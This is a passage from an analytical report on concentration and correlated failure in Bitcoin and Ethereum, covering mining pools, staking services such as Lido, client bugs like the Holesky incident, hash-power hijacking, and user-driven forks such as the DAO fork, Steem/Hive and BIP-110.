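Encrypted transactions would address that exposure. Alice would encrypt her transaction before sending it, and the key would become available only after the transaction's place in the block was fixed. A builder could not read the contents beforehand, so it could not use them to decide whether to exclude her trade or trade ahead of it. One common design splits the key among a committee that decrypts the transactions together, but enough of its members could collude to read them early.

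Fox and colleagues point out that a proposer can still drop any encrypted message it is paid to drop, and that the tip reveals information. Although the bids in their auction are sealed, the briber can work out the item's value to the honest bidder by doubling the tip. A censor might also recognize Alice from the account that pays her fee. Fox and colleagues conclude that encryption helps against censorship only if the consensus rules also force the proposer to include transactions, as FOCIL's would.

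Encrypted transactions were among the main candidates for the Hegotá upgrade, according to EtherWorld's *All you need to know about Ethereum Hegota Upgrade*. The developers did not choose them, and the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) now lists them as later work.

### FOCIL's place in Hegotá

The Ethereum Foundation (2026) reported in January that developers first considered FOCIL for Glamsterdam but moved it out to keep that upgrade manageable. They then made it the main consensus change in Hegotá. *focil-devnet-0 spec* set 31 August 2026 as the target date for a first test network. Ethereum.org lists FOCIL as scheduled for inclusion and expects Hegotá in the second quarter of 2027, with no confirmed date.

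That plan came into doubt in late November, when Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, a longtime FOCIL supporter at the research group EthLabs, proposed leaving FOCIL out for now so that developers could work on quantum-resistant signatures instead. Ribeiro (2026), in *Atualização Glamsterdam do Ethereum finalmente ganha data*, reports that opposition to FOCIL had grown and that the developers postponed the decision until their next technical meeting.

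## Concentration in pools, exchanges and staking services

The odds that FOCIL's committee will include one willing member assume that all 16 members decide separately. A company that runs an eighth of all validators would fill two of the seats on average, and a single decision by its managers would settle both. Counting independent parties requires keeping three roles apart:

- The owner paid for the machines or coins and loses money if they lose value.
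- The operator runs the equipment and, under proof of stake, holds the keys that sign votes.
- The decider chooses what goes into blocks and which branch to support.

A person who stakes 32 ETH at home owns the coins, runs the validator and decides what it does, while a customer who stakes through an exchange only owns the coins. A typical Bitcoin miner owns and operates its machines, but its pool decides what they work on.

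### The Nakamoto coefficient

The Nakamoto coefficient, which Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed in 2017, is the smallest number of parties that could control a system together. If the parties' shares from largest to smallest are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the coefficient for a threshold θ is the smallest k for which

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > θ.

For Bitcoin, θ is one half. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) explains that observers can estimate each pool's share because pools put name tags in their blocks and reuse payout addresses. In figures from about early October 2026, Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* attributes 26.6% of a week's blocks to Foundry, 21.0% to AntPool, 16.4% to F2Pool and 9.8% to ViaBTC. The two largest pools together found 47.6% and the three largest 64.0%, so the coefficient is three. It was also three in a Hashrate Index snapshot from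 about May, when Foundry had 31.6% and AntPool 15.3%.

Foundry and AntPool together are just short of a majority. If they kept exactly 47.6% of the hash power, they would still find more than half of the blocks by chance in about one week out of 16. A block's name tag also doesn't prove who chose its transactions, since a small pool can hand out a larger pool's work under its own name. If SecPool, which found 4.2% of the blocks, were handing out AntPool's work, the coefficient would be two. Binance's plan to close its mining pool in November matters little by comparison, because that pool found only 0.6% of the blocks. *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* (Brooks, 2026) nevertheless treats the closure as a further step towards concentration.

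On Ethereum, one third of the stake is enough to stop finality, more than half to censor transactions and replace recent blocks, and two thirds to finalize a branch alone and suppress evidence of double votes.

Estimates of concentration also depend on who counts as one party. The staking service Lido had 21.2% of the stake at the end of June 2026, according to Lido's *GOOSE-2026 & EGGs-2026 H1 Report* (2026). Coinbase's *Ethereum Validator Performance Report Q2 2026* (2026) puts the average share of the exchange's own validators at 12.2%. But the news site BeInCrypto, using data from Dune Analytics, listed Coinbase at 5.1%, behind Binance at 9.2% and the staking service Ether.fi at 6.3%. Dune could not attribute 27% of the stake, which may include coins that Coinbase stakes for institutions.

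Bitmine, a company that holds ETH as its main asset, owned 4.9% of all ETH in November and had staked most of it, according to Jones (2026), in *Bitmine's ETH Treasury Hits 4.9% of Supply Amid Staking Risks*. Since EconoTimes reported that validators held 35.9% of all ETH at the end of September, Bitmine could have up to 13.6% of the stake. These figures give the following rough coefficients:

| What counts as one party | More than 1/3 | More than 1/2 | More than 2/3 |
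|---|---|---|---|
| A staking service or company, with Lido as one party | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 or more |
| A company that runs validators, with Lido's operators counted separately | 3 or 4 | 6 or more | 9 or more |
| An owner of coins | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The second row includes Figment, which reports that it ran 6.3% of the stake (Figment, 2026), and counts Bitmine and Binance as running their own validators. The shares come from different months and may count some coins twice, because one company can run validators for another. The first row would be relevant to an attack that Lido's governing body could order, and the second to an attack that each operator has to agree to.

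### Why hash power and stake gather

A miner with 0.001% of Bitcoin's hash power, roughly 50 recent machines, would find a block about once every 23 months if it mined alone. It would have a 59% chance of finding none in a given year but would still have to pay for electricity every month. A pool gives miners steadier income by sharing rewards in proportion to work.

This explains why pools exist but not why they become so large. A pool with 1% of the hash power finds about 43 blocks a month, and that number typically varies by 15% because of luck. For a pool of Foundry's size, the variation is 3%. Size matters more to pools such as AntPool that pay members a fixed amount for their work, whether or not the pool finds blocks. These pools need reserves to cover bad luck, and a large pool needs smaller reserves relative to its income.

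Exchanges attract stake because their customers already leave coins with them. Staking at home requires 32 ETH and a computer that stays online, whereas an exchange customer only has to press a button. Funds that hold ETH for investors also need a custodian. According to the research firm Four Pillars, regulated products of this kind and direct staking by institutions led the growth of staking in 2026.

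A liquid staking service gives users a token that represents their staked coins. Depositors can sell the token or borrow against it while the coins stay locked. Traders prefer a token with many buyers, and lenders prefer collateral they can sell quickly, so a token becomes more useful as more people hold it. Lido's token has 67.3% of the liquid-staking market that Sandmark's *From Lockup to Liquidity* tracks, and its nearest competitor has 17.9%.

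Large operators can also earn more from extractable value because they propose consecutive blocks more often. After proposing a block, an operator with 20% of the stake has a one-in-five chance of proposing the next one too, while a home validator almost never does. The advantage appears small so far. Coinbase's institutional validators earned 2.87% a year in the second quarter of 2026, against a network average of 2.80%, and better uptime could explain some of the difference.

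### Lido: many operators under one token

Lido pools ETH deposits of any size and issues a token called stETH. According to Lido's white paper, the protocol rather than the depositor selects the pool's validators. Holders of a separate token, LDO, govern the protocol by voting in an organization called the Lido DAO, and they do not need to own ETH.

In May 2022, Lido had 32.5% of all stake, according to Four Pillars, just under the one-third that can stop finality. Its share fell to about 24% in September 2025 and 21.2% in June 2026. If Lido's 9.13 million ETH stayed constant over the summer, its share was about 20.8% at the end of September 2026. The amount staked through Lido more than doubled between May 2022 and June 2026, but other staking grew faster.

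No single Lido operator runs much of this stake. At the end of 2025, Lido reported that it had spread its curated set evenly over 36 companies. According to another Four Pillars estimate, this set held about 91% of Lido's stake in March 2026, so each company ran between 0.5% and 0.6% of all stake on Ethereum. A separate module that anyone may join can now take up to 9% of Lido's stake, according to Lido's *Staking Modules Updates*.

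The operators hold the signing keys, so the DAO cannot cast their votes. But it approves operators and keeps the list of relays they may take blocks from. In one ballot, LDO holders backed zuzu_eeka's proposal, *Nethermind → Twinstake Validator Operations Migration*, to move about 7,000 validators from one company to another. Lido's governance can also request that an operator's validators exit. In March 2026, a Lido security bulletin disclosed a flaw that could have let one operator start such a request against another's validators. The operator could not have stolen the coins, because Lido keeps the withdrawal rights.

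In 2022 Danny Ryan, then a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, argued that liquid staking protocols should keep their share of stake below the critical thresholds. He reasoned that operators under common governance could censor transactions or coordinate their blocks to extract more value, and that the extra income would attract more deposits. Alex Svanevik, a member of the Lido DAO, replied that a cap might hand the market to "a more centralized or more malicious entity with no self-limitation", as Shen (2022) reported. LDO holders overwhelmingly rejected a cap that summer. In Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), Will Shannon, who heads Lido's work on operators, similarly argued that Coinbase, Kraken and Binance are a greater danger than a protocol with many operators.

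Both men have an interest in Lido, but later events partly support their arguments. Lido's share of stake stayed below a third without a cap, helped by a campaign among stakers, and much of the new stake went to companies that both operate validators and decide what those validators do. The prediction that competitors would accept no limits looks weaker, since Coinbase promises never to exceed 30%, though this covers only the validators it runs itself, and some of its customers stake through partners. Ethereum can't enforce a cap on anyone because its protocol records validators' public keys but not which companies control them.

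Since mid-2025, a system called dual governance has given stETH holders a partial veto over the DAO. If they lock up 1% of all stETH in protest, the DAO's decisions are delayed, and the delay grows to as much as 45 days as more holders join. At 10%, the decisions are on hold until the protesters have withdrawn their ETH. This protects stETH holders from the DAO, but it does not protect other Ethereum users from the DAO and stETH holders together. If the DAO and its operators found a profitable way to censor transactions, stETH holders would share the profit and might see no reason to object.

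### Who writes a Bitcoin block

Most mining machines communicate with their pool through the Stratum V1 protocol. The pool builds a block template, which fixes the transactions and the previous block, and the machines search for a valid hash. Thousands of independently owned machines therefore support whichever branch the pool picks. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*, the pool AntPool belongs to Bitmain, the dominant maker of mining machines, and the pool Foundry is backed by the investment company Digital Currency Group.

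Stratum V2 lets miners build their own block templates and use the pool mainly to share income. In May 2026, seven pools and companies with about 75% of the hash power joined its working group, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution*. By the middle of the year, only two pools, Braiins and DEMAND, ran it in production. Braiins found 1.2% of the blocks in the October figures, and DEMAND did not appear among the named pools. Even at pools that run Stratum V2, a miner who builds templates has to run its own node and choose transactions without being paid extra, and the pool can reject the template, so most miners may well leave the choice to the pool.

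Pools also cast their members' votes on rule changes. Miners signal support for a soft fork by setting a bit in the block header, and under Stratum V1 the pool sets that bit. In July 2026, Foundry, which had more than a quarter of the network's votes, polled its customers on how to vote on BIP-110, a disputed soft fork that would restrict non-payment data in transactions. Without a poll, Foundry would have had to choose for machines that belonged to other people. Bitcoin's rules did not require it to ask its customers or to follow their answer.

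### Whether clients can leave in time

Defenders of large pools often say their size is harmless because members would leave a pool that attacked. A miner can switch pools within minutes by changing a setting, unless somebody has hijacked its machines. In June 2014, the pool GHash.io briefly held about half of Bitcoin's hash power, and its share fell after a public outcry.

However, a majority attack may take only a couple of hours, and miners have to notice it before they can respond. Each job from the pool identifies the previous block, so a miner that compared it with the public chain could detect a hidden branch. The job does not list the new block's transactions, so a miner can detect censorship only by studying the pool's published blocks, and even then deliberate omission is hard to prove.

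Leaving is much slower on Ethereum, where the exit queue releases at most 57,600 ETH a day. Even if nobody else were waiting, the clients of a large service would need months:

| Stake that leaves | Amount | Shortest time to exit |
|---|---|---|
| One former Lido operator, A41 | 0.22 million ETH | 4 days |
| All of Coinbase's own validators | 4.76 million ETH | 12 weeks |
| All of Lido | 9.13 million ETH | more than 5 months |

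A higher exit limit would cut these times to about a quarter, but Coinbase said in its second-quarter report that the change was only under consideration for Glamsterdam. Exits by other stakers add to the wait. When A41's 6,918 validators had to leave, the queue was already about 19 days long, according to Lido's *Exiting ~7,000 Validators*. MEXC reported that after a wave of thefts from other crypto projects in April 2026, the queue grew in two weeks from almost nothing to 433,158 ETH, a wait of about seven days.

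Since the Pectra upgrade, owners who control the withdrawal address can start an exit without the operator's help. The operator still holds the signing keys and keeps voting with the coins until the exit takes effect. Holders of stETH can get out faster by selling their tokens, but that only changes who owns the claim, and the same operators keep control of the stake.

Many clients of staking services would not notice if an operator withdrew its validators. When the operator Kiln withdrew all of its Ethereum validators as a precaution in September 2025, it expected the process to take 10 to 42 days (Kiln, 2025), and Lido told stETH holders that they did not need to do anything. This is convenient for depositors, but it also gives them little reason to learn who votes with their coins. In 2020, exchanges used customers' deposits to help take over the Steem blockchain, although the customers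 had not chosen to cast those votes.

The threat of departure matters because an operator may have little else to lose. Slashing would destroy mostly other people's coins. Lido deducts about 10% of staking rewards, according to Sandmark. Even if an operator with 0.5% of all stake, or about 219,000 ETH, kept the whole deduction, it would earn around 580 ETH a year at September's yield of 2.63%. Unless the operator also risks a lawsuit or the loss of its own bond, a bribe only has to exceed its expected future fees, which could be a small fraction of the stake it controls.

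## Shared software and infrastructure

Operators with different owners and no contact with each other can still cast the same wrong vote if they run the same client. Such correlated behaviour, in which many miners or validators do the same thing without agreement, payment or intent, may result from a bug, a wrong setting, a court order or a failed data centre. Collusion can break down when one member defects or informs on the others, whereas a bug can make every copy of a program fail on the same input without any cooperation.

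### Can a protocol tell a bug from a conspiracy?

Suppose validators with 20% of the stake each sign two conflicting votes in the same epoch. They may have taken a bribe, colluded, or installed the same faulty update. The chain contains the same pairs of signatures in each case, so a slashing rule cannot depend on the cause. Error logs, bank records and the client's source code might show the cause, but they are not on the chain. A group that planned to vote twice could also put a plausible bug in its software beforehand and blame that.

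Even if the protocol could distinguish bugs from attacks, it might be right to treat them the same. Two conflicting final blocks do the same damage whatever caused them, and a penalty can influence which software operators choose. But it can't deter a mistake that nobody knew about. Ethereum's correlation penalty depends on how much stake is slashed around the same time, regardless of motive, so a bug in a popular client is penalized like an attack.

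An attacker who bribed the maintainer of a validator client, or slipped a harmful change past its reviewers, could reach thousands of validators without bribing any of them. Code review and staggered updates make this harder, but the price of such a bribe depends little on how much stake it would capture.

### What a faulty client does at each share of stake

An Ethereum node runs two programs. The execution client processes transactions and checks their results, and the consensus client handles votes and the choice of branch. A fault in either can stop a validator from voting or lead it to vote for an invalid block. The consequences depend on how much stake relies on the faulty program:

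| Stake that relies on the faulty client | If the client stops voting | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Under one third | Finality continues | The correct branch keeps finalizing, and affected validators miss rewards until they update |
| Between one third and two thirds | Finality stops | Neither branch can finalize at first, and affected validators can update and return |
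| Over two thirds | Finality stops | The faulty branch can finalize, and affected validators cannot return without risking their stake |

The trap in the bottom row comes from the rule against surrounding votes. Suppose the two branches last agreed on checkpoint 4. On the faulty branch, validators justify checkpoint 5 and vote for the link from 5 to 6. Their operators then fix the bug and switch to the correct branch, where checkpoint 5 never gained enough votes. Their next vote there must start from checkpoint 4, so it surrounds their earlier vote, and Ethereum can slash them for it.

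The operators would have had no part in any attack, but if 70% of the stake made this switch together, the correlation penalty would take each validator's entire balance, or 32 ETH for a validator of the minimum size. Validators could instead stay silent until the correct branch has justified a later checkpoint. By the inactivity leak's formula, that would take about 32 days and cost each silent validator about 25 ETH.

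A bug that directly makes validators vote twice is dangerous even when the client has a much smaller share of the stake. If the client had 20% of the stake, each validator running it would lose 19.2 ETH.

*Mainnet postmortems* (Offchain Labs, 2025) cites a Miga Labs estimate that the consensus client Lighthouse may have had more than 56% of the network on 12 December 2025. At that share, a crash in Lighthouse would stop finality. If Lighthouse accepted an invalid block, the faulty branch could not finalize immediately, but the inactivity leak would drain the stake of the other 44% of validators on that branch. After about 17 days, Lighthouse's validators would hold two thirds of the remaining stake there and could finalize the branch, so developers would have about that long to get operators to update.

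### A database limit, a wrong address and a slow calculation

Bitcoin split in March 2013 because a newer version of a client accepted a block that an older version rejected. The older version's database could lock only a limited number of entries at once, and the block needed more. The newer version used a different database. About 60% of the hash power followed the newer version, so its branch grew faster, but older nodes continued to reject it.

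Developers asked large pools to go back to the older version, which moved the majority to the other branch. The split lasted about six hours, and the abandoned branch contained 24 blocks. One user reversed a payment of about $10,000 during the split. Neither version was clearly at fault, because nobody had written down the limit or knew they were enforcing it. The miners who switched lost the rewards from their abandoned blocks but no deposits.

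Ethereum's developers faced the harder version of this problem on 24 February 2025 on Holesky, a public test network. The Pectra upgrade required execution clients to read validators' deposits from a contract whose address differs between networks. According to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*, three of the five client teams had not set the right address for Holesky. Those three clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block that Erigon and Reth rejected.

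Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* why a quick patch did not solve the problem. More than two thirds of the validators had voted for the invalid branch, which gave it a justified checkpoint. Consensus clients ignore blocks that do not descend from the latest justified checkpoint they know, so even Lighthouse nodes could not reach the correct branch. The Lighthouse team had to add a setting that made the software reject that specific invalid block.

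Validators that did reach the correct branch risked slashing for surround votes. Developers therefore asked operators to switch off the protection that stops a validator from signing conflicting votes, and to vote together on 28 February. They hoped to finalize one epoch on the valid branch and were willing to accept the resulting slashing. The attempt failed. Participation later rose to 53%, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum devs push to save Holesky testnet*, still short of the two thirds required for finality.

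Finality returned on 10 March, after two weeks. Beiko and Havel (2025) report in *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* that by then so many validators were due to leave that the exit queue was full for about a year and a half. Developers replaced Holesky with a new test network. Operators could volunteer to be slashed on Holesky because its coins had no market value. The same plan on the main network would have cost them real money.

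The long stall also overloaded clients that were not faulty. Clients normally discard old data once a checkpoint is final. Without finality, some machines used more than 300 gigabytes of memory, and Lighthouse's storage for recent data grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte. Three clients were faulty even though separate teams had written them, so counting clients would have overstated how independent they were.

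The fault in Prysm, another consensus client, affected the main network on 4 December 2025. Some nodes that had fallen out of sync sent votes referring to a block from the previous epoch. To check these votes, Prysm rebuilt an old state of the chain, which is slow. Some Prysm nodes tried to do this more than 700 times at once and became too busy to respond to their validators in time.

Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, reported that 248 of 1,344 slots had no block over 42 epochs, or about four and a half hours. Participation fell to 75%, and validators missed about 382 ETH in rewards. Finality continued because validators running Prysm held less than a third of the stake. The developers told users about a workaround less than two hours after the problem began. The bug had been on test networks for a month but wasn't triggered there, because it needed a large network with many validators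 out of sync.

A similar weakness contributed to the loss of finality in May 2023. Lighthouse and some other clients repeated old votes when their execution clients stopped responding, and Prysm and Teku ran out of resources checking them. Unlike them, Lighthouse discarded such votes and kept running, which helped the chain recover. Offchain Labs noted that discarding votes could have done harm if the network had really been split.

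Offchain Labs attributes the rise in Lighthouse's share above 56% to the December fault. Operators who leave a faulty client tend to switch to the one that kept running, so a fault can reduce client diversity even when that diversity contained the failure.

Block builders also share code. On 9 December 2025, BuilderNet, a shared block-building service, produced invalid blocks after a scheduled change in Ethereum's settings, because a component taken from Reth lacked one update. Flashbots' *BuilderNet Incident Report* (2025) states that only three of BuilderNet's blocks reached the chain in about 55 minutes. The network rejected the invalid blocks, so BuilderNet lost business but the chain did not split.

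### Mining machines redirected by outsiders

Miners also share management software and internet routes. In November 2026, outsiders used both to take over hash power without buying it, renting it or bribing miners.

The first target was Commander, a platform from the mining company Luxor that lets customers configure their machines remotely. On 14 November an attacker changed the setting that determines which pool a machine works for, redirecting the work to a pool called OCEAN. The machines ran normally, so some owners did not notice at first. Luxor said the breach affected just over a dozen customer accounts and its engineers fixed the flaw in about two hours, according to Radar Digital's *Attack on Luxor diverts Bitcoin mining rewards* (2026). Luxor promised to compensate the customers in full.

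According to early reports, the attackers diverted about 64,000 machines and 13 exahashes (13 million trillion hashes) per second of computing power, but Luxor has not confirmed either figure. CoinLab's *Luxor confirms Commander breach* (2026) reported that the attackers' address had received nothing. CoinDesk later traced three payments to it, worth 0.243 bitcoin (about $15,700). Luxor's chief executive described the method as "AI-enabled" but gave no supporting technical details.

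The other campaign targeted the connection between miners and their pools. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) explains that the attacker falsely announced a route to 256 of a pool provider's 4,096 addresses. Routers can prefer the more specific announcement, so miners' traffic went to the attacker's server. Most miners use Stratum V1, which sends data in plain text and gives a machine no way to verify the server's identity.

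Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT*, the pool's own account, lists these episodes:

| Dates in November 2026 | Place | Episodes | Size of each episode | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–12 | Latin America | 19 | 120 to 400 sites, 0.036 to 0.174 EH/s | 1.5 minutes to 3 hours |
| 16 | Brazil | 1 | 3 miners in the recorded traffic | 3 minutes |
| 20 | Mostly Europe | 4 | 1,050 to 1,600 sites, 0.6 to 1.9 EH/s | 6 to 49 minutes |

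The attack diverted mining rewards without breaking into the pool or the machines, which kept hashing at full speed while their owners' dashboards showed no work. It diverted less than $17,000, compared with the roughly $83,000 that an attacker took by the same method in 2014. In the 2014 case, according to Sophos, an impostor pool sent each captured miner an instruction to reconnect.

Both attackers stole income without interfering with the chain, but under Stratum V1 whoever poses as the pool also chooses which transactions miners include and which branch they extend. At its peak, the forged-route campaign in the Braiins case captured about one in 550 of Bitcoin's hashes. This implies a network total of about 1,045 EH/s, so a majority would take 40 times the hash power reported in the Luxor case, or 275 times the Braiins peak. An attacker would also have to keep that majority long enough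 to overtake the public branch, probably a couple of hours. However, Braiins reports that similar false routes targeted the addresses of most large pools, and three pools found 64% of the blocks in October.

Stratum V2 lets a mining machine verify its pool's identity cryptographically. An encrypted version of Stratum V1 also works if the machine checks the pool's certificate, and older machines can connect through a small local program that checks it for them. Braiins offers all three, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the weakness is real and the remedies are cheap. None of these remedies would have stopped the Luxor attack, in which the machines received new instructions from the platform their owners trusted.

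### Running several clients at once

If operators spread across many clients, no single bug affects a third of the stake. But each operator then has to learn less familiar software, and most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Nakamoto opposed a second Bitcoin client, writing in 2010 that it would be "a menace to the network" because every node has to get exactly the same result and two programs rarely agree on everything. This argument is stronger for Bitcoin, which cannot fall back on finality, but using a single client did not prevent the 2013 split, which happened between two versions of that client.

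An operator can also combine clients within one validator. *Distributed validator technology* divides a validator's signing key among several operators so that, for example, any three of four must sign before a vote counts. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* proposes that such a group compare its clients' checkpoints before signing and abstain if they differ. A validator that abstained for the first day of an inactivity leak would lose about 0.05 ETH to the leak, a tiny fraction of what it could lose on a finalized faulty branch.

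The Holesky fault shows how much the choice of clients matters. A group that ran Geth, Nethermind, Besu and Reth would have had three signatures for the invalid block and voted for it. With Erigon instead of Besu, it would have abstained.

### Penalties for failing together

A penalty that rises with the number of simultaneous failures gives operators a reason to avoid the most popular client. Suppose a client with 56% of the stake has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a bug that makes its validators vote twice, and a client with 10% has a three-in-1,000 chance. Slashing would take 32 ETH from a validator on the popular client and 9.6 ETH from one on the other. The expected loss is therefore slightly lower on the less popular client, at 0.029 ETH a year compared with 0.032, even though that client is three times as likely to fail.

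Critics can fairly object that this punishes operators for choosing the best-tested software. A client often becomes popular because it has fewer bugs, and each new user helps to find the rest. The penalty also depends on other operators' choices, which nobody controls and which can change within weeks, as they did when Lighthouse's share rose. An operator that picked a client when it had 20% of the stake may end up in the majority without having changed anything.

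The defence is that a bug's damage to the network depends on the client's share. In the example, the less reliable client fails more often but can never stop finality by itself, while a single failure of the popular one could leave everyone else to bear two thirds of the problem. That justifies some extra penalty for popularity, but not necessarily the loss of an entire stake. Because the penalty is already full at one third, it also gives users no further reason to leave a client as its share grows from 34% to 70%, where the danger to the chain is greatest.

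Crashes currently give operators very little incentive to switch away from a popular client. If the Prysm fault hit a quarter of about a million validators, the 382 ETH in missed rewards came to roughly 0.0015 ETH each. Even if EIP-7716, a draft that would raise penalties when many validators are absent at once, quadrupled the cost of such a fault, each validator would lose less than 1% of a year's rewards, probably too little to persuade many operators to switch. A higher multiplier would most hurt people whose home connection failed at the same time as a popular client.

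### Proving that the software is correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. It could remove many of the bugs that make a client accept an invalid block, and would reduce the need to choose between popular and safe software. But it would not have caught all of the faults above. Prysm's calculations were correct but too slow, and proofs of correctness usually don't cover speed. The 2013 Bitcoin limit was not in any specification. A proof would have caught the Holesky error only if it had covered the address in the settings as well as the code that used it.

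If every team verified its client against the same specification, a mistake in the specification would affect all the clients. The specification would still need independent tests, on networks large and disorderly enough to resemble the real one.

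## Forks agreed outside the protocol

If a mistaken or captured majority keeps the wrong branch ahead, no rule inside the protocol will restore the right one. On Holesky, developers identified the valid branch and asked operators to move to it. This is an example of social consensus, in which users, exchanges and developers agree outside the protocol on which chain and rules count.

People carry out such an agreement by changing their software. A soft fork tightens the rules, so old software still accepts the new blocks. A hard fork makes a change that old software rejects, such as deleting a balance or replacing the mining hash function. Either can split the chain into two branches, and everyone who held coins before the split has them on both.

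How much a fork punishes an attacker depends on the market value of the new branch. The fork removes the attacker's coins from the new branch or prevents its machines from mining there, but the attacker keeps everything on the old branch. If the new branch ends up with a share w of the two branches' combined value, the attacker loses about a fraction w of what it had, which is almost nothing if the new branch attracts few buyers.

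### What the threat depends on

In theory, an attacker who expects such a fork will not attack. Rollups' week-long challenge periods rely on this idea. The argument has four premises.

Users have to recognize an attack before they can agree on a fork. A reversal of 4,000 blocks is obvious, and two conflicting final blocks carry signatures as evidence. Censorship is harder to establish. Users who were online saw Alice's transaction waiting, but anyone who joins later has to rely on their account.

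People organizing a fork also have to agree on who is at fault and what the remedy should be. If two groups both want to punish someone but choose different forks, the chain can end up with three branches and no clear winner.

For the fork to succeed, exchanges and other large businesses have to adopt it, because they largely determine which coin people can sell, and under what name. Issuers of dollar-backed coins matter too, since a fork leaves copies of their coins on both branches and they redeem each coin only once. Before Ethereum's move to proof of stake in 2022, the two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, announced that they would support only the proof-of-stake branch. On any other branch, loans secured by their coins would have had worthless collateral.

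A fork must also harm users less than the attack does, or they will put up with the attack. Even a well-supported split is risky for ordinary users. Unless the branches use different signature formats, anyone can carry out a replay, which means copying a user's payment from one branch to the other, where it is equally valid, so that the user pays twice.

The threat is weaker if any premise is doubtful. Suppose an attacker thinks recognition, agreement and the exchanges' support each have an 80% chance, provided the earlier steps succeed. It then expects a fork to succeed only about half the time, so it discounts the loss of its stake by about half.

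### The DAO and Ethereum Classic

The DAO was an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016 it collected about 14% of all ether. On 17 June somebody used a flaw in its code to move about 3.6 million ETH, then worth around $50 million, into a second contract that blocked withdrawals for several weeks. Ethereum's users had that long to respond:

1. Developers released a soft fork under which miners would leave out any transaction that moved the fund's money. On 28 June researchers pointed out that attackers could flood such miners with computation and pay nothing for it, and the developers dropped the plan.
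2. The developers then wrote a hard fork that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. About 87% of the ETH in an informal poll favoured this, but only around 5% of all ETH took part.
3. The fork took effect on 20 July, and most miners and exchanges followed it.
4. A minority who objected to editing the ledger kept mining the old branch. Within days the exchange Poloniex listed its coin, Ethereum Classic.

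The thief kept the coins on the old branch. By October they traded at roughly a tenth of ether's price, so the fork had reduced the value of the stolen funds by about 90%.

No miner had misbehaved, so the case is better evidence of whether users can agree on a remedy than of whether they can discipline a majority of miners. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, since the money sat in one place for weeks and many of the people deciding had invested in the fund. A later proposal for a similar rescue, to restore the ether locked in Parity's wallets, lost a coin-weighted poll, and developers never adopted it.

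### The deadline of 1 August 2017

In 2017, Bitcoin's users themselves made the threat against miners. SegWit, a soft fork that made room for more payments, needed signals of support from 95% of the blocks in a two-week period, and for months it had well under half. A pseudonymous developer, Shaolinfry, responded with Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP) 148. From 1 August, nodes running it would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit. Supporters called this a user-activated soft fork because it did not wait for the miners.

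When a fork tightens the rules, old nodes accept blocks from either branch and follow the one with the most work. If the stricter branch overtakes the looser one, old nodes switch to it, and miners on the looser branch lose every reward they earned since the split. Nodes that enforce the new rule never switch to the looser branch, because they reject it as invalid. A miner who thinks the stricter branch might win therefore has a reason to follow the new rule.

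In May 2017, companies and miners with more than 80% of Bitcoin's hash power agreed to activate SegWit and later double the block size. By 21 July, enough blocks had signalled for a faster way to activate SegWit, under which miners would reject blocks that did not support it. Some supporters of larger blocks left on 1 August to start Bitcoin Cash. SegWit took effect on 24 August, and the organisers called off the planned doubling in November for lack of support.

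Supporters of BIP 148 credit its deadline with getting miners to activate SegWit. But a compromise had also promised the miners larger blocks, and the dates fit both explanations. Traders could then buy futures on the coins of rival branches. Lopp writes in *BIP-110 Post Mortem* that these markets showed real demand for larger blocks, and that miners and exchanges could see from them that supporting a split might be worth the expense.

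### Steem and Hive

Steem, a blockchain for social media, let coin holders elect 20 "witnesses" to produce nearly all of its blocks. Each account could support up to 30 candidates with its full stake behind every vote, so the largest bloc of stake could fill all 20 seats. The struggle for those seats in 2020 went as follows:

1. In February Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem. It held about a fifth of all the coins, which it had said it would not use for voting.
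2. The witnesses adopted a soft fork that froze the company's coins.
3. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with their customers' deposits. Sun's candidates took over the elected seats and lifted the freeze.
4. After an outcry, Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes. The original witnesses won back some seats, and neither side had enough to change the rules alone.
5. On 20 March the opponents launched Hive, a copy of the ledger that left out the company's coins.
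6. In May Steem's new witnesses used a hard fork of their own to confiscate about 23.6 million STEEM, worth around $5 million, from 64 accounts, including opponents of the takeover.

Hive punished Sun only in part, because he kept his influence over Steem and his coins there still had value. The two sides never agreed on who was at fault. The old witnesses said Sun had captured the chain, and Sun said they had frozen property he had just bought. The exchanges that had made the takeover possible did not stay on Sun's side, and Binance later listed Hive's coin. The confiscation in May is perhaps the most worrying part for the argument that forks deter attacks, since whoever wins control of a chain can also use a fork to confiscate its defenders' coins.

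### BIP-110: a rule without miners

In 2026 some Bitcoin users again tried to impose a rule on miners, but with much less support. *BIP 110* (Ohm, 2025) proposed a one-year soft fork to keep images and other non-payment data out of transactions, mainly by banning continuous pieces of data longer than 256 bytes. Coins created before the limits took effect would be exempt.

The limits would activate early if 55% of the blocks in a 2,016-block period signalled support. Ohm justified the low threshold by saying that the proposal was urgent and would last only one year. If support stayed below 55%, nodes running BIP-110 would reject any block from 961,632 to 963,647 that did not signal support, and would apply the data limits from block 965,664, around 1 September. The proposal had no failed state, because every block these nodes accepted in that range would signal support.

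In the last full period, just under 2.5% of blocks signalled support for BIP-110. Bitcoin's previous soft fork, Taproot, won broad support from miners before it activated in 2021 and left no lasting minority chain, according to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026).

More than 50 nodes supplied the chain data in b10c (2026), in *BIP-110 monitoring stream*, which gives this sequence for 8 August:

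| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
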